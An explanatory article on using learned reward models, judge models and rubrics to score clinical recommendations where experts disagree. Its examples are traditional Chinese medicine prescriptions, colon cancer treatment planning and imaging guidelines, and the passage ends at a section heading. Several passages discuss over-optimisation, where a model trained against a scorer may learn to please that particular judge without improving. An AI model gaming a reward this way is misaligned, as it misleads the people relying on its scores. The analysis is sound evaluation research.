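# Learned reward models as evaluators in high-stakes fields where the right answer is disputed

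## Scoring an action against a state, and why the right answer can be disputed

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a situation and a response to it and returns a number for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models to train language models towards answers that people prefer. Reward models can also be used to evaluate decisions. For example, given a patient's diagnosis and a proposed prescription, a reward model can score how well the two fit, and a research group or hospital can use that score where it would otherwise need a doctor's opinion. But qualified doctors often disagree about the right prescription, and sometimes no accepted test decides between them. In those cases the ground truth is contested, and it is unclear what a high score is evidence of.

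### The scorer and its alternatives

A learned scorer is a function r(s, a) that outputs a single number, the match score. The state s is what someone has observed about the case, such as symptoms, examination findings or a diagnosis. The action a is the recommendation, such as a drug, a referral or a reply to the patient. Developers collect examples that people have judged and adjust the model until its scores reproduce those judgements, rather than writing the scoring rule themselves. Each judgement is a reference label, which may come from one doctor or from a hospital record. When developers merge several doctors' opinions by vote, average or discussion, the result is a consensus label.

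A rater can grade one pair of state and action alone, for instance as suitable or unsuitable, or can compare two actions for the same state and pick the better one. Comparison is the usual method for chatbots. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites two projects of 2022, InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, that fitted scores to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests:

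P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 3 from such a model therefore means nothing by itself. Comparing scores shows which of two prescriptions the model ranks higher for the same patient, but not whether either is good enough to give.

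A judge model is a general language model prompted to do the same job, grading an answer or choosing between two, without special training. It needs no labelled examples, though it is often given a standard answer for comparison. *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of evaluator to test language models on traditional Chinese medicine. A judge model graded most free-text answers against a standard answer, and a learned scorer rated the prescriptions. According to *CDRRM* (2026), judges' grades shift with the order in which two answers appear and with the length of an answer, and the same judge can grade the same answer differently on a second pass.

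A written rubric lists explicit criteria, such as whether the dose is within the safe range, whether the drugs interact, and whether the treatment addresses the diagnosis. A person or a judge model checks the answer against each one. Anyone can read and edit a rubric, whereas the standards a judge model applies are usually implicit in its behaviour, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out. Someone still has to choose the criteria. Automatic methods for writing rubrics often start from reference answers or preference labels, as *Many Voices, One Reward* notes, so people who disagree about the right answer can also disagree about which criteria to include.

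Word-overlap metrics are the oldest and crudest of these tools. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from text summarisation, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, so every case needs a reference text. "Give the antibiotic" and "do not give the antibiotic" overlap almost completely even though they are opposite instructions. Two sound prescriptions with different ingredients may hardly overlap.

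A learned scorer needs only the state s and the action a to produce a score, because it already learned from reference labels during training. This makes it attractive for new cases for which nobody has written an answer, but it also leaves the user with nothing to check the score against.

### What people use the score for

Some evaluators rank systems by running them on the same cases and comparing their average match scores. Li and colleagues did this with 15 language models, using the match score as one component of the total. Random scoring errors have little effect on the ranking if they fall evenly on every system. But adding more cases does not remove a bias towards one system's style, such as a preference for long prescriptions.

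Filtering requires more care. Software drafts a recommendation for a particular patient and withholds it if the score falls below a threshold, or drafts several and shows the doctor the one with the highest score. A single wrong score now affects that patient, who gets little benefit from the scorer being accurate on average. A threshold also requires a score of, say, 0.7 to mean the same thing in every case, which fitting a scorer only to comparisons within each case doesn't guarantee.

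A developer can also use the scorer as a reward, training a language model to produce outputs that score higher. A scorer that ranks finished systems tolerably well may still be a poor reward, because training reinforces high-scoring outputs, including those the scorer rates too highly by mistake. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. *Many Voices, One Reward* cites 2024 work by Frick and colleagues that found reward models to be brittle proxies for the quality of the language model that training produces.

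### A running example

Traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) is a useful case because researchers have built a learned scorer for it and its practitioners and critics disagree about so much. A TCM physician questions the patient, looks at the tongue and feels the pulse to identify a syndrome, also called a pattern, which determines the herbs. In a worked case that Li and colleagues gave their annotators, a red tongue with a yellow coating and a rapid pulse indicate "heat", and irritability and pain below the ribs locate the heat in the "liver". The physician concludes that liver heat is stirring up "wind", to which TCM attributes convulsions, so the prescription must clear the heat, cool the liver and extinguish the wind.

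The syndrome is part of the state, the herbal prescription is the action, and the match score measures how well the herbs suit the syndrome. Practitioners disagree about which syndrome a patient has and what to prescribe for it. Scientists outside the tradition dispute whether syndromes correspond to anything in the body and whether the treatments work.

### Why practitioners differ

Experts sometimes disagree because the record leaves out a fact that would settle the question. One doctor reads "fever and cough for three days" and prescribes an antibiotic, while another decides to wait. A chest X-ray might have led them to agree. Written TCM cases often leave out such facts. The 300 clinical cases in the benchmark by Li and colleagues average 189 characters, and the shortest has 52. Hanaoka, Miyamori and Ogawa‐Ochiai (2026), in *Diagnosis*, raise the same problem for Kampo, the Japanese tradition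 that grew out of Chinese medicine. They discuss a study in which specialists assigned patterns from questionnaires without seeing some of the abdominal and pulse findings. They argue that the disagreement in that study reflects diagnosis under restricted information and does not show how much specialists would differ after a full examination.

Two doctors may also choose differently without thinking each other wrong. Several classes of drug are acceptable first treatments for high blood pressure, and a doctor who picks one will usually accept a colleague's choice of another. They appear to disagree only when a form has room for just one answer. Such cases are common in TCM because, as Li and colleagues note, one patient often has several syndromes at once. One physician may prescribe for the main syndrome while another gives more weight to a secondary one. The TCM maxim "different treatments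 for the same disease" describes a related situation, in which patients with the same disease have different syndromes. If the state records only the disease, several prescriptions can each be right for some of the patients it describes. Accepting more than one answer, or describing the state in more detail, can resolve this sort of disagreement.

Rival schools of practice are harder to reconcile, because they differ about what counts as evidence. Hanaoka and colleagues describe a woman in her thirties, exhausted and dizzy a year after childbirth, whose tests are all normal. A conventional physician would treat a pale tongue as a reason to check for anaemia, and give it less weight once the haemoglobin result was normal. A Kampo physician would take the same tongue, with tooth marks along its edge, as support for a diagnosis of "qi–blood deficiency" whatever the laboratory found, so another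 blood test would not bring the two closer to agreement. Schools within East Asian medicine also disagree. When international experts drafted a list of patterns for the World Health Organization (WHO), China and Korea each worked from its own national standard, according to *Pattern Classification in Kampo Medicine*. A scorer trained on one country's labels could mark down a prescription that is orthodox in the other.

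Finally, nobody may know what the treatment does. Hanaoka and colleagues report a placebo-controlled trial of the Kampo formula rikkunshito in 247 patients with functional dyspepsia, chronic indigestion without a visible cause. Pain in the upper abdomen improved, but the formula missed the primary endpoint, the main outcome the investigators had chosen in advance. Physicians who prescribe rikkunshito and physicians who don't can both cite this trial. Asking more physicians would show how opinion divides, but not which side is right. Even unanimity would be weak evidence. Investigators testing another formula, goshajinkigan, against nerve damage from the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin stopped their trial after an interim analysis. Among the 182 patients they could assess, damage of grade 2 or worse was more common with the formula than with placebo. If a panel of experts had unanimously endorsed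 that prescription beforehand, their consensus label would have favored a bad treatment.

These causes mix in practice, and the label seldom records which of them led to it. A physician who marks a prescription "unsuitable" may have lacked the pulse reading, preferred another herb, belonged to another school or doubted that the herb has any effect, but the training data contains the same label in each case.

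### The scientific dispute over TCM

The second level of disagreement became a public controversy when WHO revised the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes countries use to record illness and causes of death. The eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022 with a chapter on traditional medicine, which at first covered East Asian systems. *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and data gaps in traditional medicine* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chapter is optional. A clinic can record a traditional pattern alongside the conventional diagnosis, and the codes are used in statistics on illness but not on deaths.

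The European academies of science and of medicine objected in *Globalization of Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Fears et al., 2019). They argued that conventional research has not substantiated TCM's concepts of body and disease, that its proposed mechanisms are often impossible to verify or refute, and that clinical studies of its herbs often fall short of ordinary methodological standards. They feared that patients and insurers would mistake the new codes for an endorsement. They granted that the tradition had contributed artemisinin, a major malaria drug, but credited the drug's success to long pharmacological research and rigorous trials, and asked that every other TCM treatment meet the same standard.

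Supporters of the chapter argue mainly that data are needed. Reddy and Fan, who work at integrative-medicine organisations, point out in *Incorporation of complementary and traditional medicine in ICD-11* (2022) that people in more than 180 countries use traditional medicine and that health systems collect little information about it. Lee and colleagues add that, without codes, reports of harm from medicinal plants bypass the usual channels for drug safety. Neither argument depends on syndromes being real, and Lee and colleagues concede that the validity of the patterns "is not guaranteed". Hanaoka and colleagues go further, claiming that pattern diagnosis is an independent framework with its own clinical value, above all for patients whose symptoms conventional medicine cannot explain or treat. But they call the independence of the two systems pragmatic, make no claim about what ultimately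 exists, and describe the trial results for Kampo as modest and mixed. One of the three reports a grant from Tsumura, a manufacturer of Kampo medicines.

WHO states in the ICD-11 reference guide that the chapter is not designed to assess traditional practice or the efficacy of any treatment, though it should help researchers who want to do so. This is slightly at odds with WHO's question-and-answer page, *ICD-11 Implementation*, where entry into the ICD depends on usefulness and on "sufficient evidence that a health condition exists". A sceptic can fairly ask what evidence qualified the patterns. Their inclusion shows that international experts could agree on a list of codes, which is a much smaller achievement than showing that the codes describe real conditions.

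The two camps disagree less about efficacy than the quarrel suggests, since both call the trial evidence uneven. They differ over what a health system should do in the meantime. Labels from TCM physicians can train a learned scorer to judge how well a prescription fits a syndrome by TCM's standards. The labels are evidence that a good fit helps the patient only to the extent that the physicians are right about their own medicine.

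### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is the repeatability of a measurement. It covers whether the same rater would give the same rating next week and whether another rater would give the same rating today (inter-rater reliability). Validity is whether the score measures what people take it to measure.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because two raters who both favor the same verdict will often agree by chance. Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 prescriptions, each calls 80 of them suitable, and they agree on 80. If their judgments were independent, they would still agree on 68 on average.

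| | B: suitable | B: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suitable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: unsuitable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If the physicians had given their verdicts at random in these proportions, both would have said "suitable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both "unsuitable" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so p_e = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means that 80% agreement is only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows that the physicians disagree most about which prescriptions to reject, since B rejects only 10 of the 20 that A rejects. If each physician had called half the prescriptions suitable, the same 80% agreement would have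 given a kappa of 0.60, so kappas are hard to compare between sets of cases with different proportions of suitable and unsuitable prescriptions.

A widely used verbal scale labels 0.375 "fair". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a preprint on evaluating AI agents, objects that the scale comes from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority for automatic graders. Caban also stresses that Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed raters who judge every case. Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha handles missing ratings and ordered scales, where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

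The usual statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or from error. If one physician always scores prescriptions 2 points below a colleague, the gap lowers the ICC for absolute agreement but not the ICC for consistency. The same disagreements between raters also lower the ICC more when the prescriptions are all of similar quality, because real differences then make up a smaller share of the variation.

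Validity needs other evidence, which Caban sorts by type. Content validity is whether a score covers all the relevant parts of what it is meant to measure. A prescription scorer that leaves out dosage, for example, misses part of what makes a prescription suitable. Criterion validity is whether the score agrees with an outside standard, such as whether patients with higher-scoring prescriptions recover more often. A valid score should also correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones, such as the number of herbs listed.

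A scorer can be perfectly reliable and fail all of these tests. With randomness switched off, it returns the same number for the same pair every time. If its training labels came from physicians who were impressed by long prescriptions, it will consistently score long prescriptions higher. Comparison with experts exposes this fault only if those experts do not share the physicians' preference. Caban gives a parallel from tests in which software simulates a human customer. If the simulated customer misrepresents speakers of African American Vernacular English, a panel of graders can agree completely about the resulting conversations and still be measuring the wrong thing. Where an outside human reference exists, he adds, kappa measures a grader's consistency with that reference, not absolute correctness. A kappa of 1 between a scorer and a panel of TCM physicians would mean that the scorer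 could stand in for the panel on cases like those in the test, but it would not answer the academies' objection.

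## How developers build a scorer and report its accuracy

Before training a scorer, developers decide what the state will include, who will label the examples, where the unsuitable actions will come from, and which errors training will penalise. A figure such as "98% accurate" depends on all these decisions, because developers usually test a scorer on additional examples of the kind they trained it on.

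### States, labels and unsuitable examples

The state can contain very little information. In the December 2025 preprint of their benchmark, Li and colleagues describe training samples that pair a single syndrome with six candidate prescriptions. A scorer can learn from such samples which herbs suit "liver heat", but it cannot learn to notice that a patient does not have liver heat, or that she is pregnant and should avoid one of the herbs. A richer state takes more work to assemble. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a language model receives a one-line summary of a patient and must request further facts from the record, such as the tumour's stage or mutations, before it recommends a treatment.

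Developers can get labels by recruiting experts to rate actions, but this is slow and expensive. They can also use hospital records, which are cheaper, and count the treatment each patient received as the right answer. However, a record shows only the treatment one clinician chose, so developers can't tell which other treatments that clinician would have accepted.

Published guidelines are another source of labels. For the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, expert panels review the literature and rate imaging procedures in particular clinical situations as "Usually Appropriate", "May Be Appropriate" or "Usually Not Appropriate". Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, turned the criteria for 30 conditions into about 1,800 labelled examples, each with a condition, a variant of it and a procedure. Unlike a hospital record,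 a guideline also lists actions to avoid. About 64% of the examples are labelled "Usually Not Appropriate", so a model could reach 64% accuracy by rejecting every procedure. The paper therefore reports macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance in each of the three categories. Rejecting every procedure would score only about 0.26 on this measure.

Tziakouri and Menolascina excluded entries on which the panels had not reached consensus. That makes the labels cleaner, but a good result on the remaining entries shows little about how a model would handle questions on which radiologists disagree. Guidelines can also differ from what clinicians do. Tziakouri and Menolascina cite a 2009 study by Bautista and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of clinicians used the imaging criteria as their main reference. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues chose hospital records over guidelines because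 they wanted their model to also learn from cases where oncologists departed from the guidelines.

Developers who rely on records still need examples of unsuitable actions, because doctors seldom prescribe what they think is wrong. One method is to alter good prescriptions to make them unsuitable. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, trained language models to write traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) prescriptions. They took prescriptions that had passed a safety check and added a herb that TCM forbids in that combination, such as *gan sui* in a prescription that contains liquorice. This gave them 37,098 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe prescription, without experts having to compare them.

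Training on these pairs had mixed results. On 53 prompts designed to provoke forbidden combinations, LLaMA-3.1-8B's rate of rule-breaking fell from 11.5% to 3.8%. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 13.2% to 18.9%, or from 7 prompts to 10. Chen, Du and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise obvious violations rather than to reason about safety. A scorer trained on spoiled prescriptions could similarly learn to look only for the added herb.

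Developers can also create a wrong answer by borrowing a prescription written for a different patient. The example is easy if one patient has a cold and the other has menstrual pain, and harder if their syndromes are similar. Some of these examples may be falsely labeled, because the borrowed prescription can suit the new patient too. Experts can also write near-misses by hand, such as a formula with the right main herb but the wrong dose. These resemble the mistakes a competent physician or a good language model would make, but they are the most expensive examples to produce, and labelers are most likely to disagree about them.

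### Training objectives

Training adjusts the scorer to reduce a loss, a number that is large when its output conflicts with the labels. Suppose that a physician has rated each prescription as suitable (y = 1) or unsuitable (y = 0). The developer can convert the match score r(s, a) into a probability p that the prescription is suitable, and penalise the scorer with the cross-entropy loss:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−r(s, a))

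L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the physician marked a prescription suitable, the loss is 0.11 when the scorer gives it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when the scorer gives it 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on training. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, developers often use the squared error, L = (r(s, a) − y)².

When the labels are comparisons, the developer can use the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the physician's choice. With a⁺ for the action the physician preferred and a⁻ for the other,

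L = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)))]

If a scorer rates the preferred prescription 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 if the other prescription is 2 points ahead. When physicians split on a pair, the loss is lowest at a lead that reproduces the split, so a small lead can mean either that physicians disagree or that the two prescriptions are similar.

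Ratings show the scorer where the boundary between suitable and unsuitable prescriptions lies, which a filter needs. But if one physician is strict and another lenient, their ratings of similar prescriptions will conflict. Comparisons avoid this problem because the physicians can still agree on which of two prescriptions is better. One case can also yield many comparisons. If three of six candidate prescriptions are suitable and three are not, pairing each suitable one with each unsuitable one gives nine pairs.

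Some developers skip the separate scorer and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Chen, Du and colleagues did with their spoiled prescriptions. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model that writes the prescriptions, with β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] in place of the match score. π(a | s) is the probability that the model in training writes prescription a for patient s, π_ref(a | s) is the same probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant, 0.1 in their work. Training lowers the loss by making safe prescriptions more probable relative to unsafe ones.

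### A prescription scorer from start to finish

Li and colleagues published their benchmark, TCM-BEST4SDT, in the journal *Scientific Data* in August 2026. They trained and tested its scorer on 12,982 records from Xiyuan Hospital, part of the China Academy of Chinese Medical Sciences. Of these, 4,532 came from internal medicine, 3,111 from surgery, 2,800 from gynaecology, 1,905 from oncology and 634 from paediatrics. Every record describes a patient who did well, though patients also recover for reasons unrelated to their prescriptions.

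Fifteen early-career TCM physicians from the same five departments labelled the data. For each case they worked out the cause and mechanism of the illness from the symptoms and the syndrome. They then analysed what each of six candidate prescriptions does and which conditions it treats, and rated how well it matched the patient's syndrome. They also wrote analyses of how the herbs work together, whether any are incompatible, whether the materials are safe, and whether pregnancy rules any out.

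Li and colleagues used 10,000 instances for training and kept 2,982 for testing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, for five passes through the training data. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones. The finished scorer scores how well a prescription matches a syndrome and writes analyses of the other four matters in the physicians' style.

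The benchmark uses the match score to grade the tested models' prescriptions. For questions about safety and the theory of herb combination, it uses the scorer's written analyses as reference answers, and a judge model compares the tested model's answer with the scorer's analysis. Li and colleagues call the scorer in this role a "Proxy Expert".

Li and colleagues tested the scorer's match score on the 2,982 held-out instances, each with one prescription, half of them suitable and half unsuitable. The scorer classified 98.52% correctly, with about 44 errors. Accuracy was 93.62% in gynaecology, 96.00% in oncology and 100% in internal medicine, surgery and paediatrics. To test the written analyses, experts chose 50 representative clinical prescriptions and judged 90% of the scorer's analyses correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the scorer can replicate the experts' consensus on matching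 and that its analyses are reliable enough to serve as standard answers.

The overall accuracy depends slightly on which departments the test cases came from. If the test set had matched the departments' shares of the 12,982 records, the same departmental results would have averaged about 98.0%. The perfect scores in the other departments matter more. All 44 errors were in gynaecology and oncology, which at the reported error rates can have supplied at most about 1,100 of the test prescriptions, so the scorer made no mistakes on nearly 1,900 others. That would be very surprising if many of them were borderline, because physicians who rate borderline prescriptions contradict one another and sometimes themselves, and no model can predict those contradictions perfectly. The test prescriptions were most likely either clearly suitable or clearly unsuitable.

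### What the tests leave open

Whether that explanation is right depends on how Li and colleagues obtained the unsuitable prescriptions, which the article does not explain. The preprint adds that the experts' ratings divided each sample's six candidates into k prescriptions that matched the syndrome well and 6 − k that matched it badly. It also names classical formulas as a source of training data alongside clinical cases, whereas the published article mentions only the hospital's cases. Neither version states who or what proposed the candidates. The 98.52% figure would be impressive if the poor matches were near-misses, but if they were formulas for unrelated syndromes, it means that the scorer can tell very different treatments apart.

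Li and colleagues also report no measure of agreement among the 15 physicians. The kappa of 0.83 in their article measures agreement between two other physicians, who wrote the benchmark's reference answers. Both were attending physicians with more than five years' experience, and the figure comes from 50 pilot cases they annotated after joint training. In the full dataset, they discussed their differences and referred unresolved ones to a senior physician. Li and colleagues describe no such procedure for the scorer's training labels. They do not say whether more than one physician rated each prescription or, if so, how the ratings were combined. Even with one rater per prescription, the 10,000 training cases required 60,000 ratings, an average of 4,000 per physician. If each prescription did have only one rater, "expert consensus" is too strong a name for what the scorer learned.

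A scorer's reported accuracy can also be inflated if the same patients appear in both the training and the test data, because the scorer could do well partly by memorizing them. TCM patients often return, and their physicians adjust the previous prescription instead of starting again. In the 124,593 outpatient records that Chen, Du and colleagues used, about 88% of visits belonged to patients with more than one visit, as far as the researchers could link them without patient identifiers. A random split of such records would put many patients in both sets. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues avoided this by assigning each patient's whole record to either training or testing. Li and colleagues do not state how they split their records, or whether the scorer's training records overlap with the benchmark's own clinical cases, some of which come from the same hospital.

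The largest gap in the testing is that Li and colleagues use the scorer on prescriptions written by language models but report no comparison of its match scores with physicians' ratings of such prescriptions. The hospital's physicians and the language models probably make different mistakes. A language model might, for example, produce a textbook formula for the syndrome but overlook a detail of the case that calls for a change. A scorer trained to separate good matches from gross mismatches could give that prescription the top score.

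### From test accuracy to trust in a passed prescription

Even if every label in the test were right, 98.52% would not be the chance that a prescription is suitable once the scorer has passed it. That chance is called precision, and it also depends on how many suitable prescriptions there were to begin with. Sensitivity is the share of suitable prescriptions that the scorer passes, and specificity is the share of unsuitable ones that it rejects. If a fraction q of all prescriptions are suitable,

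precision = (sensitivity × q) / [sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)]

In the test by Li and colleagues, q was one half. Suppose instead that a weak language model writes 1,000 prescriptions, of which 200 are suitable, and the scorer has a sensitivity and specificity of 98.5%. It passes 197 of the suitable prescriptions and 12 of the 800 unsuitable ones, so about 94% of those it passes are suitable. Now suppose the unsuitable prescriptions are near-misses and the scorer rejects only 70% of them, a figure I assume because nobody has measured it.

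| Specificity | Suitable and passed | Unsuitable and passed | Total passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 197 | 12 | 209 | 94% |
| 70% | 197 | 240 | 437 | 45% |

More than half of the passed prescriptions would then be unsuitable, although the scorer's accuracy on the original test would still be 98.5%. A hospital that used the scorer as a filter would need to know the scorer's specificity on prescriptions written by the hospital's own software. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how errors are split between suitable and unsuitable prescriptions, even on the balanced test. A scorer that passed every suitable prescription and rejected 97% of the unsuitable ones would also be 98.5% accurate on that test, but its precision would be 89% in the example with 200 suitable prescriptions.

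A scorer can also rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose 60% of system A's prescriptions are suitable and the rest are glaring mistakes, of which the scorer rejects 98.5%. Only half of system B's prescriptions are suitable, but the rest are near-misses, of which the scorer rejects 70%. If the scorer's sensitivity is 98.5% for both systems, it passes about 60% of A's prescriptions and 64% of B's, so B ranks higher.

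### Reference answers written by a model

Using the scorer as a proxy expert creates another problem, because its analysis then defines the right answer. Reference answers normally come from people, so a reader can trace any disputed mark to a person's judgement. People can't easily write them in advance for safety questions, since a language model may prescribe a combination of herbs that no expert has considered. The proxy expert can analyse any combination immediately, but if it misses an incompatibility, a tested model that also misses it gains marks, and a model that warns about it may lose them.

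The analyses were checked on 50 prescriptions. If each prescription counts once, 90% means 45 correct analyses, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. The prescriptions came from clinical practice, not from language models. Li and colleagues also do not break the errors down by subject, which matters because a mistake about the theory of herb combination would distort a score, whereas a missed contraindication in pregnancy could lead a benchmark to reward dangerous advice. For well-defined rules, a simpler option is a program like the one Chen, Du and colleagues wrote, which looks up forbidden combinations in a list that includes alternative names for the herbs. It covers far less than an expert's analysis, but anyone can inspect and correct the list.

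Li and colleagues compared their judge model, Qwen3-32B, with three senior physicians of traditional Chinese medicine who had not worked on the annotation. The physicians read Gemini 3 Pro's answers to 50 randomly chosen cases and rated their overall quality from 0 to 1 without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' combined ratings was r = 0.81, though with 50 cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.89. The judge therefore ranks this system's answers in roughly the same order as the physicians do. The correlation does not measure whether the judge is too generous overall, because adding 0.2 to all of its scores would leave r unchanged. Nor can a comparison on one system be used to test whether the judge's scores are biased for or against particular systems.

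Fairness matters here because the judge, Qwen3-32B, is also one of the 15 models in the ranking. It came fourth with a total of 0.8143, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 0.8141, so even a very slight preference for its own style would be enough to decide that order. The scorer is also a modified Qwen3 model. Li and colleagues support the benchmark with a test on four Qwen3 models of different sizes, in which each larger model scored higher. But the largest of the four was the judge, and larger models tend to do better on many kinds of tests. The result therefore shows that scores rise with size or something related to it, but doesn't show that the benchmark specifically measures clinical skill.

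### A score with weights set by hand

Chen, Du and colleagues evaluate prescriptions without a learned scorer. Their prescription quality score (PQS) compares a model's prescription with the one the physician wrote and combines five measurements with fixed weights:

PQS = 0.30 F1 + 0.35 D + 0.15 J + 0.10 C + 0.10 S

F1 and J both measure how much the two lists of herbs overlap. F1 balances the share of the model's herbs that are in the physician's prescription against the share of the physician's herbs that the model found. J, the Jaccard index, is the number of shared herbs divided by the number of distinct herbs across both lists. D measures dose accuracy, with a tolerance of 40%. C checks that the number of herbs is reasonable, and S is a safety score from the program that looks up forbidden combinations. Licensed practitioners helped choose the weights. Dosage has the largest weight because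 in TCM the dose can reverse a herb's effect. For example, rhubarb stops diarrhoea at a low dose and purges at a high one.

An advantage of PQS is that anyone can work out why a prescription scored badly. The formula's weaknesses are also easy to see. J adds no information about an individual prescription because it always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so herb overlap effectively has a weight of 0.45. Chen, Du and colleagues describe the safety term as a "hard constraint gate", but breaking one of the strictest rules only lowers S from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the total score by 0.05. S was 1.0 for every model across their standard test set, so it didn't distinguish between them.

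PQS also treats the physician's prescription as the only right answer. A prescription that shares no herbs with it gets no points for overlap or dosage, so it can score at most 0.20, however well it suits the patient. Chen, Du and colleagues acknowledge that two reasonable prescriptions may have no herbs in common. A learned scorer does not have this built-in penalty, though it may have learned a similar preference from its training labels.

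Their experiments also revealed a more mundane problem, which they call format bias. They first trained models to output only a list of herbs and doses, then to explain their reasoning before prescribing. The software that extracts the herbs from the text often failed on the longer answers. For one model, Mistral-24B, PQS fell from 0.721 to 0.380 after the second stage. Two TCM professionals rated 100 cases without knowing which stage had produced each answer. Their ratings of the prescriptions' adequacy fell much less, from 4.7 to 4.3 out of 5, which indicates that the drop in PQS was mostly due to the change in format.

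When Chen, Du and colleagues extracted only text that looked like a herb followed by a dose, the average F1 for Mistral-24B rose from 0.257 to 0.727, above the 0.550 for the bare lists. But PQS recovered only to 0.513. The formula implies that the dose accuracy D was then below a third, compared with more than three-quarters for the bare lists. The reasoning models may have prescribed much worse doses, but given the professionals' ratings, it is more likely that the new extraction method still didn't credit their doses properly.

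This affects the paper's best-known claim, that a small model, Mistral-7B, outperforms OpenAI's GPT-5 after all four stages of training. The comparison gives the fully trained Mistral-7B a PQS of 0.701 and GPT-5 a PQS of 0.664. In the stage-by-stage results, however, Mistral-7B scores 0.701 after the first stage and 0.350 after all four. Correcting for the format would raise the 0.350, but nobody can say by how much without a reliable way to extract the doses.

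### Partial credit for equivalent treatments

The colon cancer project handles disagreement more explicitly. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and kept 142 of them for testing. A language model has five turns in which to question the record and recommend a first treatment. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then compares the whole exchange with the oncologist's documented plan and reasoning. It gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, for the choice of treatment and for reasoning:

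reward = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 × (format error) − 0.4 × (no recommendation)

The last two terms are 1 if the problem occurred and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions give the treatment 5 points only if it exactly matches the oncologist's choice and the evidence supports it. A clinically equivalent treatment can earn 4. The instructions' example is FOLFOX and CAPOX, two chemotherapy combinations with similar drugs, though CAPOX replaces an infusion with tablets. A treatment of the right class that is not equivalent earns 2, the wrong class earns 1, and a dangerous recommendation earns 0. Choosing CAPOX where the oncologist chose FOLFOX therefore lowers the reward by as little as 1/15, or about 0.07, whereas PQS can take away most of the marks for a sound alternative.

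By contrast, the best-performing version of Tziakouri and Menolascina's imaging model gets a reward of 0 unless it picks exactly the panel's category. If it does, the reward is the similarity between its explanation and the panel's reasoning. For example, if the panel chose "Usually Appropriate", an answer of "May Be Appropriate" gets 0 however careful its reasoning. This rule is easier to defend for their data than it would be for cancer treatment, because they had removed the entries without consensus.

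Partial credit depends on which treatments count as equivalent. The instructions give FOLFOX and CAPOX as an example and leave every other case to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also extracted the reference plans from the oncologists' notes and is one of the models being compared. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues report no comparison of its grades with human grades.

Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules as the models. They averaged 2.91 out of 5 for their choice of treatment and 0.573 for the overall reward. The best trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, averaged 3.38 and 0.600 on the same cases. The treatment score measures closeness to what a colleague at one hospital prescribed, and the model had trained on 665 patients from that hospital, so its higher score isn't good evidence that it chooses treatments better than oncologists do. The oncologists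 may have lost points for alternatives that their colleagues would accept. The system may also have misled them, because it answers a request for a missing fact with the nearest fact it has instead of reporting that the fact is missing. Their scores are still a useful reference point because they show that a specialist can fall well short of full marks on this scale.

The penalties also affect the ranking. Across all 142 test patients, the trained Llama model averaged a reward of 0.609 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.512. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher for information and reasoning, but it failed to make a recommendation within five turns in about 17% of its attempts, compared with about 1% for Llama. The penalty for not finishing accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in average reward. GPT-5.2 lost further points because the judge is instructed to score treatment as 0 when an attempt is unfinished.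 With more turns or a smaller penalty, the two models might have scored about the same.

GPT-5.2's grades also served as the reward during training, so the Llama model could have learned to write answers that GPT-5.2 in particular grades highly. The Llama model's advantage on the test patients could reflect better treatment choices, answers better suited to this judge, or both. Oncologists could help distinguish these explanations by grading the same recommendations without knowing their source.

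## Comparisons of automatic scores with expert ratings

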